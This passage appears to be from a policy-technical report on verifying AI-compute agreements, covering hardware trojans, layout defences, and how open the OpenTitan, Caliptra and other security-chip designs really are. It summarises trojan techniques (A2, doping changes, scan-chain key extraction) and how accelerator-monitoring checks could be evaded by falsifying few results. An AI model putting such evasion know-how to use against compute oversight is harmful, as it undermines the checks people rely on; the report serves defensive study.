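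Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between hiding from tests and hiding from inspection. Doping changes are hard to see, but they have to work with existing circuits, so they can't easily have elaborate triggers and tests are more likely to expose them. The change to the random number generator is an exception because the generator's bad output looks normal. A2 has a much better trigger but leaves a small physical trace. An auditor could therefore miss A2 by relying on tests alone, or miss a doping change by checking only the wiring.

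These results also cast doubt on a common ranking of the threats. Rekhi and colleagues assign a severity of 10 to a trojan inserted by a designer, integrator and manufacturer working together. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, which makes the designer the greater threat. They reason that designers know which inputs are rare, while manufacturers have to add hardware that makes a trojan easier to detect. But A2 adds almost no hardware and a doping change adds none. Published RTL would also give the manufacturer much of the designer's knowledge. Yang and colleagues note that a public specification makes it easier to choose which part of the chip to attack.

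### Can a layout leave an attacker no room?

Designers typically fill only 60 to 70 percent of the positions available for cells, to leave room for wiring. The Ibex layout in OpenROAD's tutorial fills 30 percent. A foundry could insert a trojan in the gaps, so several proposed defences try to close them. Some pack the whole chip more tightly, while others fill the gaps near sensitive circuits with cells that an attacker can't remove without leaving evidence.

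*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) presents ICAS, an open-source tool that measures how well these defences work. For a given trojan, ICAS counts the ways to pair a gap large enough to hold it with a sensitive wire the attacker could still reach. If the trojan has to keep up with the chip's clock, the gap must also be close enough to the wire.

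One study analysed more than 60 layouts of three open designs in a 45 nm process: a processor, an encryption accelerator and a signal-processing accelerator. It considered four trojans, ranging from the analog A2, which needs two standard cells, to a 187-cell circuit that leaks an encryption key. A digital version of A2 needs 91 cells instead of two.

Sixty of the layouts were versions of the same processor with different settings for density, clock speed and signal timing. Denser packing reduced the number of large gaps, but some remained even at 90 percent density. Changing the clock speed and timing helped only slightly. Filling the gaps near sensitive wires reduced the attacker's options without eliminating them. Some defences were ineffective, and the better ones still left tens to thousands of possible ways to insert a trojan.

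These figures are counts of theoretical openings, and an attacker might fail to exploit many of them. The study also assumed that the attacker already knew which wires were sensitive. But it considered only trojans that add circuitry. It did not cover changes in doping or the exchanged cells that Dorschel and colleagues later used in Ibex, so a perfect ICAS score would not rule out either.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, describes a later contest that tested the defences against human attackers. Four teams with 23 designers between them protected layouts for a 7 nm process, and three experts tried to insert trojans. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. The rules required the protected designs to pass all timing and manufacturing checks and barred both sides from relying on filler cells. Even the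 most heavily optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

An auditor could still use a tool like ICAS to reject layouts that make an attack unnecessarily easy. ICAS took between 38 seconds and 18 minutes to analyse each version of the processor. But it needs the netlist, the layout and the foundry's process files, so outsiders could not run it on a project that published only its RTL.

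### Has anyone found a trojan in a real product?

There is little public evidence that anyone has secretly inserted a malicious change into a chip. Reimann and colleagues write that practical cases are "not conclusively documented", and *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* mentions only unconfirmed reports. The best-known story, also unconfirmed, is that a trojan caused a Syrian radar's failure to warn of an airstrike. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) cites a 2012 paper by Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods that announced the discovery of a backdoor in a military chip. Knechtel and colleagues cite the same paper more cautiously, for "potential" trojan vulnerabilities in military-grade chips.

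There is better evidence that the wrong chips can reach sensitive equipment. Becker and colleagues note that the chip broker VisionTech faced charges in 2010 for selling counterfeits. Many were destined for systems such as train brakes, fighter radar and missile controls. Those chips were fakes rather than trojans, but a state could use the same route to deliver altered ones.

SEMI calls trojans a tangible threat, not a theoretical one. Laboratory work shows that they are feasible but doesn't show how common they are. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that they are rare, because a good trojan passes the usual tests and a thorough physical search destroys the chip. States negotiating an agreement would have to plan for an attack whose probability nobody can estimate well.

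### Layers of checks, with the most for critical chips

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, April 2026) reviews the threats from design through manufacturing and the available countermeasures. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, which fits the evidence from doping changes, A2 and the layout defences. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strongest assurance for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm.

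Layering checks is appealing partly because it raises the detection rate. If two independent checks each catch 90 percent of trojans, together they catch 99 percent. But if both compare the chip with cell drawings from the same dishonest supplier, they are not independent, and one false drawing could defeat them both.

Fully auditing every chip in a data centre would be infeasible, but tiering makes the cost more manageable. Under an AI agreement, guarantee processors and their roots of trust would presumably belong in the top tier, because a trojan in one of them could falsify the evidence the agreement depends on.

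Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral third-party verifiers and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without revealing their secrets. They want the system to work even between geopolitical rivals. Such states may find it hard to agree on a neutral body, as Petrie and Aarne warned about inspections of whole AI programmes. A body that examined only chips might be easier to accept because its job would be narrower, but the foundries would still have to let it in.

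## Which parts of OpenTitan and Caliptra are open, and which are not?

OpenTitan and Caliptra are roots of trust with public source code, and both have reached commercial chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending one of them to make a guarantee processor, which would be among the chips that most need a thorough audit. How thorough that audit could be depends on how much has been published besides the source code.

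### OpenTitan and its first chip

By 2014, Google had concluded that off-the-shelf security chips could not give it enough assurance and that it needed its own. Dom Rizzo, then at Google, began working on an open design around 2015, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The OpenTitan project started in 2018 with commercial and academic partners, including the Taiwanese chip maker Nuvoton and ETH Zurich. lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, England, hosts the project, maintains the code and manages the agreements that protect users from intellectual-property claims.

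lowRISC's *OpenTitan* describes three versions of the design. Earl Grey is a complete chip that sits on a circuit board beside the processors it protects. Darjeeling is a block that a chip maker can build into a larger chip, and Rivos, which designs RISC-V processors, has announced that its server chips use it. Peppermint is another built-in block, for products such as wearables that have little space or power to spare.

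Earl Grey is a small computer built around Ibex, the processor core that OpenROAD's tutorial takes from source code to layout. According to OpenTitan's datasheet, Ibex runs at 100 MHz, and a second copy executes the same instructions in lockstep so that a fault in one copy causes a mismatch. Separate circuits handle encryption, hashing and the arithmetic for public-key signatures. The chip has 32 KiB of read-only memory for the first boot code, 1 MiB of flash for later firmware, and 2 KiB of one-time-programmable memory (OTP) for permanent settings and secrets. An alert handler collects warnings from around the chip and triggers a response.

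In February 2025, Google announced that Nuvoton had started fabricating production chips and said it expected Chromebooks to include them later that year. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) confirmed in March that Chromebooks on sale had the chip. By July, lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) described Earl Grey as in mass production.

Public accounts leave it unclear whether Google had deployed the chip in its data centres by early December 2026. In March, Google expected to do so "later this year". lowRISC mentions "several Google products and services" without naming them. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German laboratory, tested the chip. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* says in one place that the chip will "soon" be in Google's data centres and in another that it is already in servers.

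Nuvoton does not sell the chip on the open market, so an auditor can't simply order a batch to take apart. Ran Klier of Nuvoton told The Stack that selling it that way would require much more customer support, and described it as a long-term product. Someone could still buy Chromebooks and remove the chips, but these may not come from the same batch as the chips in a data centre.

### An inventory of Earl Grey

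The table marks each layer of the production chip as published, available under contract, or secret, and notes where the project's public documents do not settle which applies.

| Layer | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | Published | OpenTitan releases it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it |
| Test environment | Published | Google lists the verification code among the public files, and OpenTitan posts test results |
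| Firmware | Partly published | Reference firmware is public, but lowRISC describes vendor-specific software as proprietary |
| Boot ROM | Source code published | OpenTitan lists the boot code as part of the design's software |
| Cell library | Unsettled, presumably under contract | Foundries usually restrict their libraries, but the documents do not name this one |
| Flash, OTP and other memories | Controllers published, memory blocks under contract at best | lowRISC describes memories as proprietary to foundries and chip vendors |
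| Analog blocks | Interface published, circuits secret or under contract | lowRISC describes these as proprietary too |
| Layout | Not published, terms of access unsettled | Google's list of public files includes no layout |
| Layout tools | Unsettled | OpenTitan's set-up guides cover simulation and reconfigurable chips |
| Foundry process | Unsettled | lowRISC says the next chip will use a different process, but names neither |

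OpenTitan's published design and tests contain more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog. Anyone can simulate the design or load it onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure, and OpenTitan supplies ready-made files for this. An auditor could give the FPGA and a real Earl Grey chip the same inputs and compare their behaviour. The comparison would cover only the digital logic, because the FPGA has its own memories and clocks.

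The auditor also has to find the right version of the source. OpenTitan's newer code and main documentation now describe Earl Grey 2, the next chip, which does not exist yet. For the chip that Nuvoton makes, OpenTitan directs readers to a separate branch, earlgrey_1.0.0.

Publishing the boot code matters because the chip runs it before checking anything else. But two chips with identical RTL and boot code can behave differently. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* recommends that settings in OTP determine how the boot code responds to each tamper warning. It might halt the chip, record the warning and then halt, or ignore the warning. An auditor would therefore need to know the settings in each production batch as well as the code.

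Companies that pay to join OpenTitan get more than the public does. The listed benefits include integration guides, checklists and documents for security certification, which would help a firm build its own chip from the design. Nothing in the list suggests that members also receive Nuvoton's layout.

Without the netlist, layout and foundry files, outsiders can't repeat the steps that turned the RTL into Nuvoton's chip, or run ICAS on the result. In 2025 Google described the chip as having "a fully transparent design and origin", which makes it sound much more open than the inventory shows. Mark Hayter, a founder of Rivos, was more precise, telling The Stack that everyone could examine the design "down to the register-transfer level".

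Google points out that anyone who doesn't want to buy the chip can manufacture it. Two states could do this together, choosing a foundry and publishing more about their chip than Nuvoton has about its own. They would need to find or design replacements for the closed blocks. lowRISC sells engineering help with moving the design to other foundries. Because the states would be making a new chip, they could not rely on tests of Nuvoton's analog circuits or layout.

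Even staying with the official design would mean repeating some of the work, because Earl Grey 2 replaces the flash and fuses with resistive RAM, a newer kind of memory that keeps its contents without power. lowRISC expects design work to continue in public through the first half of 2027.

### What the closed analog block controls

The most important closed part is probably the Analog Sensor Top (AST). It regulates the chip's power, generates its clocks, releases it from reset, produces raw random bits, and contains sensors for physical attacks. The digital logic can't run without it. OpenTitan publishes a description of the signals between the AST and the rest of the chip, so an auditor can see what the block should do but not how it does it.

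The AST produces four streams of random bits at about 50 kHz, and published logic checks their health before the chip uses them. These checks can catch a stuck or badly biased source, but they would be unlikely to catch a circuit whose random-looking output its designer could predict. Becker and colleagues' altered generator passed statistical tests for much the same reason. Reading the RTL would not reveal such a circuit either.

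The tamper sensors raise a similar difficulty. When a sensor detects something, it sends an event to a published controller, which forwards it to the published alert handler. The event travels as a pair of opposite signals, so an attacker can't suppress it just by forcing one wire high or low. But this protects an event only once the sensor has sent it. If the sensor doesn't respond to a certain kind of laser pulse, the alert handler never receives an event.

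Nuvoton also controls most of the AST's countermeasures through its settings registers. On a production chip, the boot code copies their values from OTP. To judge the defences, an auditor would need the circuit, the meaning of each register and Nuvoton's chosen values. According to Google's *Sensor Control Technical Specification*, the open side can read back "a small amount" of status information from the AST.

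A secret sensor design may still work well, and physical testing can provide evidence of how well. But tests like Fraunhofer AISEC's only show how the sampled chips respond to the attacks the laboratory tries, so they can't rule out a weakness that someone planted for an attack the laboratory didn't think of.

### Caliptra, a block inside other chips

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 as a common root of trust for data-centre chips. It started at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. The CHIPS Alliance, part of the Linux Foundation, then took over the open implementation (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Unlike Earl Grey, Caliptra is a block that a manufacturer puts inside its own processor, accelerator or storage controller.

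Caliptra's digital design is at least as open as OpenTitan's. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists a public specification, together with RTL and firmware under an Apache licence. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, adds that the tests, test benches and coverage reports are public. Kelly puts the full subsystem at about 1.64 million logic gates, some 62 percent of them for cryptography. The largest part, with 521,000 gates, speeds up newer encryption and signature methods that quantum computers should not be able to break.

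The two designs share some parts and people. Google reports that developers are adapting OpenTitan blocks for Caliptra, and lowRISC has helped improve the tests for Caliptra 2.2. An auditor who has studied one design would therefore have less to learn about the other, although a flaw in a shared block could affect both.

The closed parts of a chip that uses Caliptra are outside the Caliptra core. The host chip's maker supplies the memories, the fuses and the noise source for random numbers, which sit in a wrapper around the core. The cell library, layout, design tools and foundry process are those of the host chip, so its maker decides how secret they are. Newer versions of Caliptra also include a second processor for firmware specific to the host. The project publishes reference code for this processor, but a manufacturer can add its own.

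A manufacturer can also customise the RTL. An auditor who has read every line of Caliptra would still need evidence that a particular accelerator contains that version and connects it properly. The project licenses a Caliptra trademark, which might provide some of this evidence, depending on what a manufacturer must show to get it. But the four founding companies control the trademark and settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. All four are American, so a Chinese auditor might not find their approval very reassuring.

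### Which AI accelerators contain Caliptra?

Public documents only partly show which chips will use Caliptra. According to the CHIPS Alliance specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. These categories are too broad to identify any particular AI accelerator.

The evidence that Caliptra is in use is most suggestive for Google's TPUs, the AI accelerators it designs for its own data centres. Google (2024) names Caliptra as one component of its Titanium security architecture and says it helps to establish trust in firmware on "CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". In a separate document, Google says that it extended Titanium to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium. Recent TPUs therefore plausibly contain Caliptra, but Titanium has several components and a given chip may not use them all. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025)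 describes a later TPU with an "integrated root-of-trust" that supports secure boot, but does not name the design.

AMD's documents also leave it unclear whether its accelerators contain Caliptra. AMD's brochure for its MI350 accelerators advertises secure boot and an identity based on DICE, a standard way of deriving a device's identity from a built-in secret and its firmware. Caliptra uses DICE, but so does OpenTitan, and a proprietary root of trust could too. AMD's (2026) announcement of the MI400 series mentions secure boot and encrypted links between accelerators but doesn't name Caliptra. By contrast, Axiado says that its server control chip integrates Caliptra, but that chip is not an AI accelerator.

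Nvidia helped to found Caliptra, but that alone does not establish which Nvidia accelerators use it. The manufacturers could settle the question with a sentence in each product's documentation. Until they do, negotiators can't assume that the accelerators already in data centres have an open root of trust.

### What a root of trust can vouch for

A root of trust attests to a device's identity and boot state. According to Google, Caliptra provides an identity and measurements, which are stored hashes of firmware and configuration. A verifier who trusts the key and knows the hashes of the approved firmware can conclude that a genuine device started with that firmware.

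Even this conclusion may depend on closed hardware. During Caliptra's boot sequence, the host chip's root of trust takes some measurements and passes them to Caliptra. A signature on one of these measurements shows what Caliptra received, but the Verifier has to trust that the host chip measured accurately.

A chip's identity and boot state don't show what the accelerator computes after booting. It could use the same approved firmware to serve customers and to train a forbidden model. According to the CHIPS Alliance specification, Caliptra boots and creates its chain of identity certificates in less than 200 milliseconds. Its processor then stays idle until another part of the chip sends it a request, so it isn't counting operations in the meantime.

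Software can narrow the gap if the measured software includes a program that admits only approved workloads, because a Verifier can then infer something about what ran. Google does this in Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' data on TPUs and runs only attested workloads on its trusted machines. But an attacker might exploit a flaw in the approved program after the measurement, and a closed accelerator might not execute the program faithfully. Google can accept some of this risk because it designs the TPUs and operates the machines, whereas a state checking its rival's data centre does neither.

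### From a root of trust to a guarantee processor

OpenTitan and Caliptra already have some of what a guarantee processor needs, including secure boot, protected keys and circuits for signing. They mainly lack a way to observe the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne's Interlock would do this from the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator. OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip communicates over much slower links, such as full-speed USB at 12 megabits per second, than a modern network card, which carries up to 800 gigabits per second.

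Even with a faster connector, designers would have to add specialised circuits to examine the incoming data and recheck the arithmetic. At 800 gigabits per second, about 1,000 bytes would arrive in each cycle of Earl Grey's 100 MHz clock. With Caliptra's 400 MHz clock, it would be 250 bytes per cycle, still far more than a small processor can examine. Rechecking 1/192 of an H100's peak 8-bit arithmetic would take about 100,000 operations per Earl Grey cycle. The added circuits could easily be bigger than the root of trust itself, and OpenTitan's 40,000 nightly tests would not cover any of them.

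Memory is a smaller problem. The log that Petrie and Aarne propose for counting operations takes about 30 bytes per accelerator, so Earl Grey's 128 KiB of main memory could hold entries for about 4,400 accelerators if it held nothing else. A large training run uses many times that many. Designers could add external memory, but they would have to encrypt and authenticate its contents. They would also need to write and check the software that builds the log, and put the device and the accelerator in a secure enclosure, because Earl Grey's sensors protect only that chip.

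Whether the root of trust is a separate chip or a block inside the processor also affects the audit. Google warns that an attacker can tamper with the slow connection between an external root of trust and the firmware it checks, and says that one inside the processor is harder to compromise. But because Caliptra is built into the accelerator, inspectors who wanted to examine it in silicon would have to open the accelerator or persuade its maker to let them see at least that part.

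Caliptra's developers are working on making it the only source of encryption keys for other blocks in the same chip, including those that protect network links and memory, which could supply one missing piece. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists an October talk on this by engineers from Marvell and Altera. The design resembles the arrangement in which a small auditable processor controls the keys while conventional hardware encrypts the traffic. The encryption hardware would still belong to the host chip's maker, and the proposal covers key distribution, not counting or checking an accelerator's operations.

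## Can a security chip be made with open tools alone?

Open tools can produce the digital part of a security chip. Several teams have taken processors and encryption circuits from RTL to working silicon largely with open software, and the largest design is close to the size of a root of trust. But a security chip also needs unpredictable random numbers, memory that keeps its keys when the power is off, and a layout the foundry will accept. None of the projects below got all of these from open sources.

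The projects' results suggest that the foundry's files and a few specialised blocks are now a bigger problem than the EDA tools. Dom Rizzo, in 2026 slides for GlobalPlatform, a standards body for secure chips, instead calls the lack of open EDA tools "possibly the highest bar" to open silicon.

### HEP's prototype security module

In 2021, a German consortium of universities, research institutes and companies began the HEP project (also called VE-HEP) to build a hardware security module, mainly for cars. *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS* (Henkes, Reith et al., 2024) describes a design based on VexRiscv, an open RISC-V processor. The team worked in SpinalHDL, a newer hardware language, largely because the open synthesis program Yosys did not yet handle SystemVerilog reliably. They simulated the design, ran it on an FPGA and converted it to Verilog. OpenLane, which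 combines Yosys with OpenROAD, then produced a layout for IHP's 130 nm process.

The first chip had the processor, an AES encryption circuit, a unit for the large-number arithmetic behind public-key signatures, and 256 KB of memory. Henkes's one-slide announcement, *ASIC at IHP with OpenLane*, described it as "Fully functional!" The target speed was only 25 MHz because a bug forced the team to switch off the step that chooses cell sizes. The second chip added masking, which splits secret values into random shares so that the chip's power consumption reveals less about them. The masked circuit passed its tests on an FPGA, but the team had not yet repeated them on finished silicon.

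In their abstract, Henkes and colleagues describe a flow "using only free and open tools". Further on, they list four steps that needed closed ones:

- Commercial software inserted the scan chain, a structure for testing the finished chip.
- A proprietary program checked the design rules.
- A proprietary program compared the layout with the netlist.
- IHP used proprietary tools to add metal fill, the extra shapes that even out each wiring layer.

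The two checks found no errors in the layout that the open tools had produced, which is good evidence for those tools.

The scan chain is the most worrying item on the list. It links registers in series so that a test machine can load and read their contents. Henkes and colleagues warn that it can become a backdoor to encryption keys. In experiments on another IHP chip and an Intel FPGA, they used optical probing to locate registers in the chain and extract their data, even when the test mode was unavailable. HEP relied on a closed program to insert this chain, which reaches much of the chip's internal state. OpenROAD and KLayout, an open layout viewer and checker, already had open versions of most of the other missing functions, but not of scan-chain insertion.

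The first two chips also used IHP's proprietary PDK. Memory took up 10.2 of the first chip's 11.5 square millimetres, so someone with only the published source would have seen the logic for about a tenth of the chip's area. IHP was developing its open PDK at the same time, and the project later moved to it. HEP Alliance's public repository, *hsm*, has the files for building the module with the open PDK.

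Even with an open PDK, the module would lack two parts that a root of trust needs: non-volatile memory and a trustworthy random number generator. Henkes and colleagues found no suitable open version of either, so they left both out. The chip keeps its firmware in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It can do the arithmetic for signing, but it can't generate a key by itself or store one through a power cut.

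A partial remedy came when IHP (2025) announced that two commercial suppliers, eMemory and its subsidiary PUFsecurity, would let academics use their one-time-programmable memory and root-of-trust blocks in chips based on IHP's open PDK. The root-of-trust block derives each chip's identity from tiny manufacturing differences. IHP expected the first production runs by the second quarter of 2026 and linked the offer to DI-SIGN-HEP, a successor project based on Caliptra. The licence covers only non-commercial research, so two governments would need a different one for a treaty chip. The closed blocks would also hold the keys, which an auditor would most want to protect.

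Hardware designer Bunnie Huang explains in bunniestudios' *Name that Ware, January 2023* (2023) that foundries don't let even chip designers look inside their fuse blocks. A foundry could therefore put the same backdoor in every fuse block it supplies, though Huang suspects the change would be detectable.

### OpenTitan blocks at 16 nm

Google's Open Se Cura, a framework for building auditable roots of trust, used a much newer process. In *Open Se Cura*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report the first measurements of selected OpenTitan components in 16 nm silicon. They used OpenROAD for physical design and closed tools where no open tool existed for that process.

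*Building Confidence in Open IC Design Using OpenFASOC* (Saligane, 2023) gives more detail on what is apparently the same chip, made through Intel's university programme. The chip had OpenTitan's AES and hashing circuits, key manager and public-key accelerator, as well as an all-digital random number generator, one of the parts HEP lacked. It measured 2.18 square millimetres and ran at 28 MHz, compared with 100 MHz for the production Earl Grey. The paper does not explain the low speed, so we can't attribute it to the open tools.

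OpenROAD handled placement, routing and timing optimisation, and proprietary tools did the rest, but neither source lists the steps that used them. For an earlier 12 nm chip, Saligane lists sign-off "using PT", presumably Synopsys's PrimeTime timing program. The 16 nm chip probably needed a similar program and Intel-approved layout checks, but that is an inference. Saligane describes only one part as fully open from RTL to layout, a temperature sensor that appears 24 times on the chip.

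Intel's process design kit (PDK) is confidential, so an outsider with the same version of OpenROAD still could not reproduce the layout. HEP had more closed steps than its abstract implied, but its later files let anyone try to reproduce its layout.

### How big a design can open tools handle?

Most chips made with open tools have been tiny. *Challenges with Basilisk and where the Future is going* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at more than 600, most of them with under 50,000 gate equivalents, a measure of size based on one simple logic gate. Basilisk has 2.7 million gate equivalents. Of these, 1.14 million are logic, about five times as much as in the HEP chip, and the rest are mostly memory.

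To make Basilisk with open tools, the ETH Zurich team built a new front end that lets Yosys read industrial SystemVerilog directly. Together with better synthesis scripts, it cut the logic area by a factor of 1.6 and raised the estimated clock speed from 33 to 77 MHz. The finished chips normally run at 62 MHz and reached 102 MHz at a higher voltage. Sauter and colleagues compare Basilisk with a related design made with commercial tools by counting the gates on the slowest path, which largely removes the effect of the manufacturing process. Basilisk has 51 gates on that path, fairly close to the commercial version's 46.

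The new front end matters for security chips because OpenTitan's source is in SystemVerilog, the language that HEP's designers avoided. Basilisk is also about as large as Caliptra without its block for quantum-resistant cryptography. That version of Caliptra has about 1.12 million logic gates, and Basilisk has slightly more if Kelly and the Basilisk team count gates in roughly the same way. But a Caliptra made the way Basilisk was would run well below its usual 400 MHz, and Basilisk is a general-purpose computer without a security chip's analog sensors.

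Circuits designed with open tools are still larger and use more power than those designed with commercial tools. In *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP*, a small control circuit at 50 MHz needed 828 cells and an estimated 4.37 milliwatts with the open flow, compared with 497 cells and 2.00 milliwatts with the commercial flow. The open version was 53 percent larger. The extra area and power would matter a great deal in a phone but hardly at all in a device next to a 1,200-watt accelerator.

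Open tools have been slower to replace proprietary ones for the final checks. According to September 2025 slides from PULP Platform, the open-hardware project behind Basilisk, ETH's chip design course had switched mostly to open tools but still used proprietary ones for design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks. It also needed them to generate test patterns and to simulate the chip with realistic delays.

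Newer processes are becoming usable with open tools, though progress is uneven. ECOS Team (2025), a Chinese group that helps maintain ICsprout's open 55 nm PDK, announced plans for a chip made entirely with open blocks and tools. In April 2026, *Democratizing Silicon* (Benini, Gürkaynak and Wallentowitz, 2026) still described practical designs in that process as "a bit far away". By August, ECOS Team had a working RISC-V chip, RetroSoC, running at 100 MHz, according to the conference talk *ECOS Studio* (COSCUP, 2026).

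ETH's next chip, SeyrITA, is a test of open tools at 22 nm. It will run small AI models and should be 10 to 15 times the size of Basilisk. Benini and colleagues report that improving and tuning the tools raised its clock speed from 231 to 360 MHz and cut its area by 42 percent. They also say they run into problems daily. The chip had not gone to the foundry by April, and its GlobalFoundries PDK is closed. Universities that just want a working 22 nm chip still tend to buy commercial software. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes two chips for GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process, both designed with commercial tools. The project used its open flow for SkyWater's 130 nm process.

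### Why openness thins out at advanced nodes

Benini and colleagues give the example of a clock generator they designed in 2016 and have since adapted to processes from 65 nm down to 7 nm. Other groups keep asking for it, and the designers want to give it away. But the layout contains foundry data covered by a non-disclosure agreement, so they need the foundry's permission. The 22 nm version also uses standard cells that now belong to Synopsys, which has to agree too. They also need permission from the EDA vendor, because most academic licences don't allow users to pass on what the tools produce. Getting permission takes six months on average, and the designers have to start again for each new recipient.

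A slide in the same talk illustrates how strict these agreements are. It shows the same type of logic gate in two processes. The gate from IHP's open library measures 5.76 by 4.22 micrometres, while the slide gives the dimensions of the 22 nm gate only as "YYμm x ZZμm".

Memories and fast connections are even harder to make open-source. Scheffler and colleagues think the high-speed circuits linking a chip to its memory or to other chips may be the biggest hurdle. These circuits are partly analog, need expert designers, and depend heavily on the manufacturing process and design tools. Open designs usually use slower digital links instead. Designers of an advanced chip would therefore probably have to license these blocks, as Occamy's designers did for its memory interface.

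The final checks depend on the PDK as well, since even an open checking program needs the foundry's rule files.

Suppose that every tool in a 16 nm design flow were open but the PDK and cells were not. An auditor could read the RTL and examine the tools' source code, but would still face several obstacles:

- The auditor couldn't repeat the flow, because the tools need the confidential files as input.
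- The netlist would name each cell, but the auditor couldn't see the transistors inside, or check for the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues exploited.
- Licensed memories and interfaces would appear as boxes with labelled pins.
- An auditor who signed the agreements and got everything might not be allowed to show the evidence to anyone else.

The last obstacle is especially hard to handle in a treaty, because each state has to convince itself and perhaps its allies. A foundry could admit inspectors from both sides under one agreement, but their governments would have to take the inspectors' conclusions on trust, which is close to what open source was supposed to replace.

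Huang's own security chip combines open and closed parts. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes a 2026 chip made in TSMC's 22 nm process, with a 350 MHz VexRiscv processor and 4 MiB of non-volatile memory. Huang added the open processors to a chip that another company, Crossbar, was already paying to make. Everything that computes on data has public source code. The closed parts include the internal bus, USB circuitry, clock generator, voltage regulators and input/output pads. Huang argues that the closed parts are effectively "wires", because whatever goes in one side should come out the other, and users can test whether it does.

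The argument works better for some parts than for others. A bus that usually passes data unchanged could still alter one value after a rare trigger, and Huang concedes that nobody can rule out backdoors in such parts. A voltage regulator carries no data, but it could disturb the circuits that do. Still, Huang expects open silicon to take more than a decade to produce economically competitive chips, and would rather have a mostly open chip now.

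### Which verification jobs could an open chip do?

A guarantee processor has several jobs, and some are much slower than others. Nobody has built one with an open flow, so the answers in this table are inferences from related chips.

| Job | Closest open result | Could an open 130 nm or 55 nm chip do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing statements | HEP's working chip has the arithmetic unit | Yes, probably at least one signature a second |
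| Creating and storing keys | A digital random number generator at 16 nm; closed memory blocks at IHP | Not yet with open parts alone |
| Reading sensors | Temperature sensors with a fully open layout flow | Yes for slow readings; precise analog sensing is less certain |
| Hashing logs | Basilisk's 62 MHz logic | Yes, if the logs arrive at moderate speed |
| Encrypting traffic at 800 gigabits per second | Basilisk's digital link to other chips | No |
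| Rechecking accelerator work | Basilisk now, perhaps SeyrITA later | Only a small sample |

Signing doesn't need a fast chip. A small processor takes some millions of clock cycles to compute an elliptic-curve signature, which is a fraction of a second even at HEP's 25 MHz, so a device that reports once a minute would be idle most of the time. Tamper sensors don't need speed either, but they have analog parts that someone must design, and *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* found that commercial tools are still better at precise analog layout.

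A simple circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes about one byte per clock cycle, or 62 megabytes per second at Basilisk's clock speed. It could hash Petrie and Aarne's 30-megabyte log for a million accelerators in about half a second. That is fast enough for periodic reports but would be far too slow if accelerators attached the full log to every message.

The chip can't encrypt at network speed, mainly because data can't get onto it fast enough. Sauter and colleagues give the speed of Basilisk's link to other chips as 62 megabits per second in their 2025 paper and 77 megabytes per second in the later slides. Even the higher figure is about 1,300 times too slow. The encryption itself would also be difficult. A fast AES circuit handles 16 bytes per cycle, so the chip would need about 100 of them at 62 MHz, or more than 60 at 55 nm and 100 MHz. Monitoring the accelerator's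 memory would be even harder. Scheffler and colleagues list 8 terabytes per second for Nvidia's B200, compared with 124 megabytes per second for Basilisk's own memory controller.

A chip like Basilisk could recheck a small fraction of an accelerator's work, despite being far slower. Most of that work is multiplying matrices, and each number in the result comes from one row and one column. If the row and column each have 10,000 one-byte values, rechecking one number means fetching 20 kilobytes and doing 10,000 multiplications. Basilisk's link could deliver the data for almost 4,000 such checks per second, and a circuit that did one multiplication per cycle could complete about 6,000. An H100 at its peak 8-bit rate would produce about 100 billion of these numbers per second.

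That is a tiny sample, but detecting large-scale cheating depends more on the number of checks than on the fraction of results checked. If 1 percent of the accelerator's results were false, the chip would come across dozens of false ones every second. An operator who passed off a training run as customer traffic would have to falsify far more than 1 percent. A cheat who changed only a few chosen results would almost certainly go undetected.

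SeyrITA could sample much more. PULP Platform (2025) gives a target of one or two trillion operations per second at 500 MHz, depending on the version. At the 360 MHz reported so far, the faster version would manage about 1.4 trillion, compared with the roughly 10 trillion Petrie and Aarne would like. At that speed, it could recheck about one in 1,400 of an H100 accelerator's results. If 1,000 results were falsified, SeyrITA would have about a 50% chance of missing them all. If 10,000 were falsified, that chance would fall below one in a thousand. However, SeyrITA uses a particular 8-bit number format, and a checker has to match the accelerator's arithmetic closely enough to distinguish falsified results from rounding differences.

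Both estimates assume that a faster, closed chip captures the traffic and supplies genuine samples. The accelerator must also commit to its results before it has information about which ones the checker will select.

It is becoming easier to design a single package for the closed chip and the open one with open tools. In July 2026, IHP released a kit that its *Open chiplet design* (2026) describes as the first European open-source kit for designing multi-chiplet assemblies that a factory can make. A short connection inside one package would be harder to tap than a cable, but the interposer connecting the chips would be another part to inspect.

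## Does publishing a design make a chip safer?

Publishing a chip's source code (RTL) lets outsiders look for flaws, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will. OpenTitan's design and tests are too long for anyone to read every line with equal care, and its nightly tests cover only the situations their writers thought of. Auditors can check more with information-flow tracking, which follows a secret through the circuit, and formal verification, which can cover every possible input at once.

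### Following a secret through the circuit

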